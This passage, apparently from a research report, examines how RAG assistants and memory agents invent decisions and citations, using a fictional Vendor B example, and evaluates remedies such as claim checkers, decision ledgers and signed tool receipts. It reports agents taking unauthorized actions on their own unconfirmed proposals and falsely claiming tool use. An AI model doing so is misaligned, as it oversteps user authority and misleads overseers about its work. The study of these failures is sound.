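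Failures also differ in whether everyone sees the same thing. If a database entry is wrong, every employee who looks it up gets the same wrong entry. With a language model, one employee can get the answer that the group approved Vendor B, while another gets the answer that it deferred the decision. Avizienis et al. would call this an inconsistent failure. The contradiction could expose the error, but only if the two employees compare answers.

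### The Vendor B question in older systems

The table shows what an employee might see after asking each system when and why the firm chose Vendor B.

| System and problem | What the employee sees | Kind of failure | What might prompt a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database without a matching entry | An empty result | Silent, if the firm did choose Vendor B | Knowing that the database is incomplete |
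| Search engine without a good match | A list with the 3 March minutes and the price email | Silent, if a better document exists | No title or extract mentions a decision |
| Dead link to a decision record | An error page | Signaled | The error message |
| Outdated wiki page | A tidy page that names the previous supplier | Unsignaled content failure | An old editing date |
| RAG assistant | An approval on 3 March because of price, with a citation | Unsignaled content failure | Nothing, until someone opens the minutes |

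The empty result is harder to interpret than it looks. It means only that no entry matches the query. To conclude that the firm never chose Vendor B, the employee has to make what the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in 1978, called the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, any simple statement that does not follow from the database is false:

$$\mathrm{CWA}(D) = D \cup \{\neg A : D \nvdash A\}$$

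Here *D* is the database, *A* is a simple statement about named things, such as "the firm chose Vendor B", and the crossed symbol means that *A* does not follow from *D*. For every such *A*, the rule adds the denial of *A* to the contents of the database.

The closed-world assumption suits an airline timetable because the airline lists all its flights. If the timetable shows no nine o'clock flight to Oslo, there isn't one. The assumption suits a database of decisions only if somebody enters every decision. If the firm chose Vendor B in an unrecorded phone call, an employee who relies on the assumption will wrongly conclude that it did not. The more cautious open-world assumption treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false.

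The closed-world rule can contradict the database. Suppose the database records that the firm chose either Vendor B or Vendor C, but not which. Neither "the firm chose Vendor B" nor "the firm chose Vendor C" follows from that record, so the rule treats both as false, although one of them must be true. Ordinary tables cannot hold such either-or statements, so the problem arises only in databases built on richer logic.

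A closed-world reader takes a gap as proof that nothing happened, while the assistant makes almost the opposite mistake and fills the gap with an invented event. A careless database query can come close to doing the same if it matches the meeting to the email by the vendor's name and puts the date and the price in one row. But the row would not contain the word "approved", so the employee would have to assume that a decision was made.

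A search engine retrieves documents, as a RAG assistant does, and may return the same two from the same index, but the employee then has to combine them. An employee who reads only the titles might guess, as the assistant did, that the group approved Vendor B in March because of its price, but would probably know it was a guess.

A dead link is the easiest failure to notice because the server returns an error code. The reader learns that a document is missing, though not what was in it. An assistant's citations can also fail this way, whether the links are stale or invented.

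An outdated wiki page is the closest of these to hallucinated continuity, because it is fluent, looks official and is wrong. But it usually carries more clues, since a typical wiki records who last edited a page and when, and keeps the earlier versions. Kavanagh objects to retrieval tools that present old decisions as clean answers without the age of the source, conflicting records or a named owner. An assistant that summarizes an outdated page can drop the date and present an old statement as current.

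### The argument that hallucinated continuity is worse

Kavanagh thinks that a tool which exposes ambiguity teaches people to investigate, and one that hides it teaches them to trust summaries too quickly. This suggests an argument for ranking hallucinated continuity above the older failures:

1. A gap in the record invites inquiry.
2. A fluent answer with a citation ends it.
3. The false answer leaves no trace in the record, so nobody comes across it later.
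4. A false account of a decision is therefore more likely to survive and guide later action than a missing one.

The claim that gaps prompt people to ask further holds best for a dead link, where the error page shows that something is missing. It is weaker for an empty database result, because a reader who assumes the database is complete has no reason to do so. Others may notice the gap and drop the question. Researchers could test the claim by giving some employees an empty result and others a false answer, then counting how many in each group ask a colleague.

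Researchers have given much more attention to the claim about cited answers. It combines two ideas, that citations make people trust an answer and that people who trust it look no further.

### Do citations make people trust an answer?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read search results on nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI answers, but some participants saw it labelled as AI output and others as ordinary search results. Some of the AI versions had reference links, which could be valid, broken or invented.

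Links raised trust in the AI versions, and bad links raised it as much as good ones. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI. Participants also trusted the AI version less than the same text presented as ordinary search results, so the links had to overcome some initial distrust. Because Li and Aral varied the links but not the facts, the experiment shows that a bad link can make people trust an answer more, but not how much it would increase trust in a false answer.

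*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports that random citations raised people's trust in GPT-4's answers, but less than relevant ones did. In March 2024, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Relevant citations were links that a search engine had found for the answer, and random ones were links from somebody else's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

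*Search Arena* (2025) analyses online votes by people who compared answers from two models that search the web. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29), and favoured those with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on the votes.

The minutes of 3 March contradict the assistant's claim, and this evidence suggests that citing them would not help the assistant. But it may still help, because contradicting citations could have been too rare for the effect to be measured well. Voters can also recognize a contradiction only by looking at the source, and an employee who sees only a marker for the minutes cannot tell whether they contradict the claim.

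The number of citations seems to matter mainly when one answer has none. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the number no longer predicted votes once both answers cited at least one news source. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that one citation raised trust as much as five.

Specialists are harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, reports that they clearly prefer relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citation count exceeded its rival's. Drawing on a wider variety of sources raised the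 chance by 1.8 points.

In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons, researchers also marked answers down when the citation markers did not match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so these markdowns do not show that the researchers caught real sources that failed to support a claim.

Hou and colleagues showed the same pairs of answers to four language models, which could not open the sources. All four preferred varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. On the larger set, the same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models judged and by 1.8 points when the researchers did. Developers often use models as judges when they train other models, so they may be rewarding answers for looking well sourced.

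For the Vendor B question, the finance lead is somewhat like these researchers, since they know the subject and have access to the minutes. A new employee is more like the people who vote on Search Arena, and is also more likely to need the assistant than the finance lead, who was at the meeting.

### How often do readers open the sources?

Web searches now allow a rough comparison between a list of links and a written answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's written summary with cited sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to result pages with an Overview.

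They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

This finding is consistent with the claim that a fluent answer ends inquiry, but people may also have stopped because the answer was correct. The study estimated that a summary was associated with roughly 20 to 30% higher odds of ending the session after searches that began with a question word, and 60 to 80% higher odds after other searches. People who ask a question often stop at the results page even without a summary. The researchers collected the search pages in April, so some people who searched in March may have seen a different page.

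People check citations more often than this in experiments, though still not often. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had one. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over the citation to see the web address, so participants probably read the source less often than that. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

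Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. When they had checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that bad citations mainly raise trust among people who don't check them. But people who already distrust an answer may be more likely to check, which would produce the same pattern.

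Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Despite this instruction, the students hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%, even for the chatbot whose references attracted the most attention. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Twelve students are too few for reliable percentages, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

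In Li and Aral's experiment, however, people who saw reference links clicked more and spent more time on the results than people who saw the AI answer without links. Some of the extra clicking must come from having more to click on, but the extra time suggests that links can also encourage people to look further.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people wrote next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When users engaged with a checkable claim in an answer, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. If the answer contained a web address, the ratio of requests for support to acceptance was 1.73 times as high as for answers without one, and the ratio of disputes to acceptance was 1.86 times as high.

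The ratios should have been below 1 if citations simply ended inquiry. But these are only associations, and sceptical users may ask for links and then question what they get. The records also do not indicate whether anyone opened a link, and a user who asks "are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

These studies support only a weaker version of the argument. Citations, even bad ones, often raise trust, and most readers do not open them. But citations don't reliably stop people from asking questions, and in some settings they may prompt more. The participants were mostly asking about public matters, with little at stake. An employee about to sign a contract might check more carefully, but would also have fewer outside sources to check the answer against.

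### The value of being able to check

On one view, a false answer with a real citation is better than the same answer without one, because the reader can check the source. If a wiki page states "we use Vendor B because of its price" without a reference, the employee may have no way to check the claim. The assistant's citation leads to the minutes, which show that the decision was deferred.

That is true for a reader who opens the minutes, but many answers give the reader no source to open. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of answers with checkable claims, and a web address in only 1.33%. Their software overcounted such wording, and correcting for its errors lowers the first figure to about 21%. The released conversations had also lost some of their links, and about 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had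 no source left in the record. The gap is still large, and a phrase such as "according to the minutes" can sound like a citation even when the answer provides no source.

Making answers easier to check may not change how people use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. In a test with 26 people, it lowered trust in the language model compared with a standard interface, but it did not significantly change how much they relied on the model's answers. The paper suggests that lack of time may have kept several participants from editing the answers. A test this small could also have missed a moderate effect.

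Even a low rate of checking can be enough on a wiki, because all its readers share one page. If each reader checks with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* readers checks is

$$1 - (1 - c)^n$$

If *c* is 10%, close to the rate of mouse checks that Ding and colleagues found, the chance that at least one of 20 readers checks is 88%. If *c* is 1%, the rate at which people click on the sources in Google's summaries, the chance is 18%. Both figures are somewhat too high because real readers are not independent, and a page that looks reliable to one will probably look reliable to the others.

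A reader who finds an error on a wiki can correct the page for everyone, but an assistant gives each user a separate answer. Suppose 20 employees ask about a proposal, and the assistant tells each of them it was approved when the minutes show it was deferred. If one employee checks the minutes, the other 19 will still believe it was approved unless that person tells them. An assistant can therefore leave more people misinformed than a wiki does, even if errors are equally common and users check equally often.

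### What trace does the error leave?

An ordinary RAG assistant cannot edit the archive it searches, so the minutes still record the deferral after the assistant wrongly reports an approval. This makes the answer easy to disprove, but it also means that nobody reviewing the archive will find the false approval, which exists only in a chat window, perhaps in a log, and in the employee's memory. If the employee then writes it into a report, the claim enters the record under their name, with nothing to show that an assistant made it up.

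Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that hallucinations often lack an identifiable author or agenda, and suggests that this may make people less likely to challenge them. If a wiki page is wrong about Vendor B, an employee can ask the person who edited it, but nobody at the firm wrote the assistant's answer. Shao also cautions that researchers have not yet established whether hallucinations are especially persuasive.

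Agent memory does leave a trace, which is the false note itself. Avizienis et al. call an undetected fault in a system's internal state a latent error, and it becomes a failure only when it affects what the system delivers. The note "Vendor B approved" is latent until somebody asks about billing. Someone who inspects the memory before then could find and correct it. But unless the system has kept the original conversation, the note looks like any other record, and it may be the only evidence left of what happened in March.

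The argument therefore holds for a read-only assistant but has to change for an agent with memory. The agent's error is easier to find by inspection, but more dangerous if nobody checks, because later answers can cite it.

### People misquote their sources too

Human authors also cite real sources for claims that those sources do not support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations in the medical literature. It defines a quotation as any claim attributed to a source, whether verbatim or not. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT.

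Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One serious error they describe is a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, with references that never mention the disorder. A minor error might be reporting "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients. Rates varied widely between studies, and the analysis suggests that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

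The error rate did not improve over the four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported a rate of 25.4%, but the later fall comes from a change of method. Authors often cite one reference several times, and the new analysis accounts for this when estimating how many quotations the errors came from. With the same adjustment, the rate in the older studies is 17.0%.

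In the tests of deep research agents, the best AI tools' citations failed 21 to 23% of the time, which is close to the human rate. Many other systems failed about half the time, roughly three times the human rate. The comparison is loose because language models judged the AI citations, while people judged the medical ones. The medical figure also counts as failures some citations of a review instead of the original paper, where the claim may still be correct.

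Human misquotations can also grow as they spread. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes a cascade in which later authors repeat a miscitation without checking the original. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies* (2026), a surgical review, documents an example. An often-cited analysis had found that the object's size and how long it had been in the body made no significant difference to whether surgeons could remove it without an operation. Four later publications cited the analysis as showing that such factors did matter.

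Two of the four introduced further errors. One turned the object's size, 10 cm, into a distance inside the body. The other added a category of "hard or sharp objects" that the original does not contain. Similarly, an agent's notes can turn a remark that the firm "may" move to Vendor B into a decision to do so. Three other publications reported the original finding correctly.

People can therefore build a false but well-documented account of the past without AI, which weakens the claim that hallucinated continuity is a wholly new kind of failure. But the reviewers could trace this account because each paper is still available as first published, with named authors and a date. To trace one built from a chatbot's answers, they would have needed the logs of other people's conversations.

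### When the system leaves things out

An AI memory can also fail as older systems do, by returning too little. In HaluMem's tests of memory systems, 18 to 35% of answers were omissions. Sometimes the missing information is still in the memory but never reaches the model that writes the answer.

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories*, shows how this can happen. The study tested a shared memory for several agents on invented records of a project, including 50 decisions still in force. In one trial with a limit of 3,200 characters, roughly a page of text, the system displayed only four of the 50 decisions and left out 295 items in all. In the study's main tests, the memory still held every current decision before the length limit cut the output, so the limit, and not forgetting, is the likely cause here too.

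The output included a notice that items were missing, which makes this a signaled failure in the terms of Avizienis et al. A careful reader would know not to treat the list as complete. The study did not test whether a language model would use the notice. A model that ignored it might make the closed-world assumption and report that the firm had never decided on a billing vendor, or might guess.

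An omission can also make the past look more settled than it was. In one of the main tests, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the system displayed all 50 current decisions but none of the 40 conflicts between records, because the software listed conflicts last and ran out of space. Every decision shown was genuine, but a reader would not have known that any records disagreed.

When dos Santos Filho reserved a fifth of the space for conflicts, all 40 reappeared without displacing any decisions. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same change recovered only 11 conflicts and reduced the share of decisions shown from 44% to 34%. The records were artificial and had repetitive patterns, so the percentages may not apply to a real company's memory.

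## What reduces invented citations and false memories, and at what cost?

In the shared-memory test by dos Santos Filho, reserving space for conflicts under a tight length limit left less room for decisions. Most remedies for invented citations and false memories involve a similar trade-off: they prevent some false statements but lead to fewer answers or require more storage, time or human work. None of them deals with all four errors.

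### Declining to answer

A system can prevent the false approval by using a model to check, before answering, whether the retrieved documents contain an answer. If they don't, the system abstains or searches again. Rashtchian and Juan recommend adding such a check. For the Vendor B question, it should prevent both of the assistant's errors, because the minutes and the email contain neither a decision nor a reason for one.

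The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the retrieved documents are insufficient, but this loses useful answers. Suppose 100 questions have insufficient documents, and the model would answer 40 correctly and 35 wrongly, and decline 25. Abstaining on all 100 prevents 35 errors but loses 40 correct answers. Those proportions are realistic for public facts, but the rule probably loses far fewer correct answers in a company archive, where models can rarely supply the missing information from training.

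Joren and colleagues tried a softer rule. They used the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right to predict wrong answers, and the system declined the questions with the highest predicted risk of error. A developer could set a stricter cutoff for medicine than for casual use. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The sufficiency label made no difference for Gemma 27B on the Musique questions.

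The confidence estimate can be expensive. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct. They saved money on the sufficiency label by using a smaller rater, which agreed with people in 88% of cases, compared with 93% for the best rater. The smaller rater processed the documents in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole set sufficient if it rated any piece sufficient. This method could fail in an archive where the March minutes record the approval of Vendor B and the May minutes record its reversal, because the rater would accept the March piece on its own.

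Training models to abstain worked less well. When Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with the answer "I don't know", the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral abstained more but also gave fewer correct answers.

### Limiting what the model can cite

A closed design, which lets the model cite only the passages in its context, prevents invented sources and adds almost no delay. However, the model then cannot cite a real document that the search missed. In an open design, a link checker such as urlhealth can remove most bad addresses after the model has written them.

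Neither method ensures that the passage supports the claim, and some instructions may make the problem worse. *VeriCite* (2025), a method for improving citations in RAG, instructs the model to cite at least one passage in every sentence. Following this instruction means attaching a citation even to a sentence that no passage supports. *VeriCite* also includes a "supporting evidence check", but its prompt tests only whether a passage helps answer the question. The minutes of 3 March do help, so they could pass even if they don't support the claim.

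A stricter approach makes the model quote the source before it states a claim, so that software can confirm the quoted words appear there. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often such quotes supported clinical claims. Among claims with at least one genuine quote, the quotes met a strict standard of support for 79% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's. By a lenient standard, the rates were between 87% and almost 100%.

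Most of the genuine quotes therefore at least addressed the right point, but many claims said more than the quoted words supported. Claim length mattered for two of the models. GPT-5.4-mini's quotes fully supported 77% of its claims shorter than 25 words and 51% of those with 35 words or more. A developer could ask for short claims with a quote each, though the answers would be choppier. The Vendor B assistant could still accurately quote "the group discussed Vendor B" and then report that Vendor B was approved.

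### Checking each claim against its source

After the model answers, a second program can compare each claim with the cited passage. Some systems use an entailment model, trained specifically to judge whether one text implies another. Others prompt a general language model to make the comparison.

The instructions have to separate sources that support a claim from those that are merely relevant to it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of bad citation. The source may be unrelated to the claim, cover the topic without containing the claim, contain it with different details, contradict it, or support only a weaker version. The minutes of 3 March, for example, contradict the assistant's claim because they record that the group deferred the decision. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tells the checking model to confirm that any quoted words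 appear on the cited page, and not to accept a case merely because it concerns the right area of law.

Suppose an archive assistant produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 do not support their claims. A checker flags 80 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 830 citations that pass, 20 do not support their claims, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the system deletes all 170 flagged citations, it loses a tenth of its sound ones. If a person reviews the flagged citations instead, they have 170 to read rather than 1,000.

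More generally, let *u* be the share of unsupported citations, *c* the share of these that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. The share of unsupported citations among those that pass is

$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on the system being checked. If half of the citations are unsupported, as in tests of many deep research agents, the same checker passes 550 citations, of which 100 (18%) are unsupported.

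Real checkers differ mainly in how many sound citations they reject. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report on 25 subjects. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into the report. The models rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the sound citations.

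We can also use the published scores for the models at the two ends of that range to work out how often each accepted a bad citation. The table applies those rates to the 1,000 citations.

| Checker | Unsupported caught (of 100) | Sound flagged (of 900) | Unsupported among those passed | Sound among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 | 90 | 2.4% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86 | 165 | 1.9% | 66% |
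| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 423 | 0.4% | 81% |

GPT-OSS-120B accepts almost no bad citations, but it flags nearly half of the good ones. These figures are rough projections from a single report full of planted errors. Leung and colleagues built on the method Onweller and colleagues had used to score deep research agents, so overly strict judges may also help explain the low scores in the Onweller study. A judge that rejects 18% of sound citations would score a perfect agent at 82%.

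More expensive models are not reliably better checkers. The most expensive model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B. It scored highest for judging support, but the uncertainty ranges of all eight models overlapped. *DocScope* (2026) compared models with human labels on whether statements were consistent with a long document. GPT-5.4, at 1.6 cents per question, and GPT-5.5, at 3.2 cents, both matched the human labels about 91% of the time. The people who labeled the statements agreed with the majority label only 92% of the time, so the comparison has little room to show improvement.

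A checker that does well on easy mismatches can miss realistic ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker set to catch 90% of mismatches made by pairing claims with the wrong passage from the same paper. It caught only 37% of the claims that people labelled as unsupported in another collection. At that rate, with the same 90 false alarms, the checker in the worked example would miss 63 of the 100 bad citations, and 7.2% of the surviving citations would be unsupported.

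Sometimes the checker can't get the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts for peer reviewers. The tool found the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online. The tool took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly to find and download papers.

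*RefVerifier* matched a human annotator's verdict on 71% of 145 citations from eight real manuscripts. Most disagreements arose because the tool was too cautious, rating citations "partially supported" where the annotator rated them "supported". In a separate test, the same model was 72 to 73% accurate when people selected the passages and 59 to 64% accurate when the tool retrieved them.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy fell when models had to locate the evidence in longer or multiple sources. The study tested six models on claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, using 1,913 claims in total. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If that holds for company archives, a checker would be better at confirming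 the date of the meeting than at spotting the false approval.

### Keeping the original words

Agents with memory need a further safeguard, because a claim checker can only compare an answer with what is in memory. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations, stores each memory with the time, the speaker, the exact words, a summary, a search vector, tags, and a pointer to its place in the transcript. For the agent's March conversation about Vendor B, the record would show that the agent had made the proposal, and the pointer would lead to where the manager changed the subject.

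Keeping the original alongside the summary takes more storage and may preserve private remarks that a summary would have left out. The original also helps only if somebody checks it. In *REMORA*, the answering model reads the summary, and users see the original words if they ask what a memory is based on, so a wrong summary can still produce a wrong answer.

*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that each memory in its system can be traced to an original observation, provided the system has kept that observation. The proof holds even if the summary is false.

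According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory*, Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, while Supermemory keeps the source passage. The paper's own system adds new entries without overwriting old ones and labels each with its origin, such as a document, a dialogue or an inference. The system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) also stores verbatim evidence and derived claims as different types of record, so that an inference cannot be mistaken for a quotation.

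### Checking a note before storing it

It would be better to keep false notes out of memory altogether. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a guide for developers on Amazon's cloud platform, recommends comparing an agent's output with its source material before it enters memory. It also advises against relying on the model that wrote the output to report its own uncertainty. The guide gives no figures for how well this works.

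Liu and Zhao's results are discouraging. They asked three language models to accept or reject 391 real notes, of which 313 had support in the earlier conversations and 78 did not. Depending on the model and method, the checks accepted 59 to 89% of the unsupported notes. With the most detailed check, Qwen accepted 284 of the supported notes (90.7%) and 60 of the unsupported ones (76.9%). This reduced the share of unsupported notes in memory only from 20% to 17%, and 29 supported notes were lost.

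Showing the checker more of the conversation helped it keep good notes. Many true notes cite only part of their evidence. Gemma accepted 58% of these when given only the cited passages, and 95.5% when given passages from the wider history. But Liu and Zhao found that asking a model to verify additional details, all of them true, could make it reject more valid notes.

### Separating proposals from decisions

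Jiajun Chen and colleagues developed a more targeted remedy for agents that treat their own proposals as the user's decisions. After each conversation, a model updates a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, what it covers, and whether it is pending, confirmed, limited, revised or rejected. Before the agent takes any action with outside consequences, such as sending an email, the software checks the ledger and looks for relevant exchanges in the original conversation. If the arrangement is still pending, the agent has to ask the user first.

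With LangMem as the underlying memory, the ledger and checks cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. The agents also more often handled both versions of a scenario correctly, acting if the user had accepted the proposal and asking if the user had ignored it. That rate rose from 17% to 36% for DeepSeek and from 21% to 51% for Qwen. Even with the ledger, DeepSeek got at least one version wrong in 64% of scenarios, and Qwen did in 49%.

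Much of the benefit may come from the checks rather than the ledger. In a comparison using the memory system MemOS, the researchers applied the same rules and searched the original conversation, but kept no ledger. Adding the ledger clearly helped DeepSeek, but the gain for Qwen was too small to distinguish from chance.

The system needs an extra model call after each conversation and more before each consequential action. If the first check before an action breaks down, the software allows the action anyway, which is convenient but risky for an agent that can sign contracts. A strict ledger could also annoy users, because an agent that waited for explicit agreement would keep asking about things they considered settled. In the WildChat conversations, users explicitly accepted 7% of the assistant's proposals, and another 2% with limits, far fewer than they accepted implicitly.

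### Keeping every version

Another approach is to store original documents instead of writing notes. This fits the finding that agents often do better with raw records than with rewritten lessons. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem et al., 2026) describes a memory for organizations that stores each document whole with its date. The system uses no language model during storage, so it cannot rewrite a proposal as a decision at that stage. If the minutes record that Vendor B was approved in March and that the decision was reversed in May, both records stay in the memory.

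If a question concerns a particular date, Mem++ first excludes all later documents. It ranks the rest by how closely their words and meaning match the question, and gives the answering model the best matches with their dates. The model then has to determine which version applied.

Yehia and colleagues tested it on OrgMemBench, a set of 73 questions about 443 documents from a fictional organization. The table shows scores out of 100 with GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model.

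| What the question asks about | Questions | Mem++ | Ordinary RAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision that replaced an earlier one | 15 | 67.7 | 66.1 | 40.8 |
| Where a decision came from | 15 | 65.9 | 79.7 | 55.0 |
| When something was true and when it was recorded | 7 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| What the record showed on a past date | 15 | 83.0 | 40.9 | 25.1 |
| The chain of reasons for a decision | 15 | 21.5 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
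| Contradictions | 6 | 47.2 | 75.4 | 52.8 |
| All questions | 73 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 36.9 |

Keeping the original text seems to matter. Mem++ and ordinary RAG both keep it, and both scored well above the best system that rewrites its sources (A-Mem, at 44.5).

The evidence that Mem++ improves on ordinary RAG is much weaker. Mem++'s whole lead comes from the 15 questions about a past date, the only ones for which it could exclude later documents. On the other 58 questions, RAG averaged 58.6 and Mem++ 51.0. The date filter may therefore be the most useful part of Mem++, and a developer could add one to ordinary RAG. With GPT-4o-mini, Mem++ scored 44.2 overall and RAG 43.4, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

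No system scored above 23 on the chain of reasons for a decision, even when it kept every document. The second half of the employee's question about Vendor B is about such a chain.

The model scored only 17.8 when given the whole archive. Yehia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model can't tell which version applies even when it has all the documents. But the benchmark passes only the first 40,000 characters of retrieved text to the answering model, and the archive is about 256,000 tokens long. If that limit applied here too, the model saw only a small part of the archive.

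Adding a document to Mem++ takes little computation because it needs only one vector. However, the store keeps growing, and the answering model has to read full documents. Mem++ retrieved about 27,500 tokens per question, though OrgMemBench's limit cut off more than half of the documents before the model saw them. The benchmark also supplies no author field, so it provides little evidence about the value of recording who wrote each document.

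### Requiring a log entry for past actions

Software can check an agent's claims about its own actions against records of its tool use. If an agent reports that it emailed Vendor B, the software that ran the email tool should have a record of sending the email. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates a signed receipt each time an agent uses a tool. The receipt records the tool, the time, the number of results and some key facts. The model never has the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for something it didn't do.

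Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. It caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The six types of error were equally common, but their detection rates average 87%, which doesn't match the overall 91%. The system caught 94% of invented tool calls and 82% of inferences presented as facts. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make on their own.

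Verifying that something did not happen requires a wider search than verifying that it did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks a claim that an agent used a tool against the log entries cited for that claim, but checks a claim that the agent did not use a tool against all the recorded calls. It rejects any claim that fails its check.

A real receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore links each claim to the exact words in the source, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer. This record would show that an assistant had relied on an uncorrected version of the minutes. The paper's separate check of whether the source supports the claim wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% of those with previously unseen kinds of error.

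Receipts work well for "I emailed Vendor B" but not for "the manager approved Vendor B", because an approval in conversation involves no tool. A firm could require people to enter decisions in a log and forbid the agent from reporting any decision without an entry. The agent would then miss every decision people made by phone and forgot to record.

### Errors that pass every check

None of these source checks establishes citation faithfulness, because a checker given only the sentence and the minutes must return the same result whether the model took the approval from the minutes or recalled it from a press release.

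A log of what the model retrieved can show that the meeting minutes were in the context, but not that the model used them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, treats whether a memory was retrieved and whether it influenced the answer as separate questions. Changing a document and asking the question again can test for influence, but the model has to generate at least one more answer for each document.

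Source checks fail in a similar way when the error is already in the store. If an agent's memory contains the false note "Vendor B approved", an answer that repeats and cites the note will pass a support check. A better checker would only confirm the match more reliably. Basu's receipts have the same weakness. About 1.3% of the claims the system marked as fully verified were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

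Exposing such an error requires evidence from outside the store, such as the original conversation or a signed contract. Good records then make the damage easier to repair. AWS's memory service marks outdated notes as invalid instead of deleting them, so that engineers can trace how an error spread. AWS also advises rechecking everything the agent stored in the same session as the error. *From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes linking each memory to the answers, actions and later notes it affected.

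Original records can also be wrong. If a secretary typed "approved" by mistake, the firm would have to ask the people who were at the meeting.
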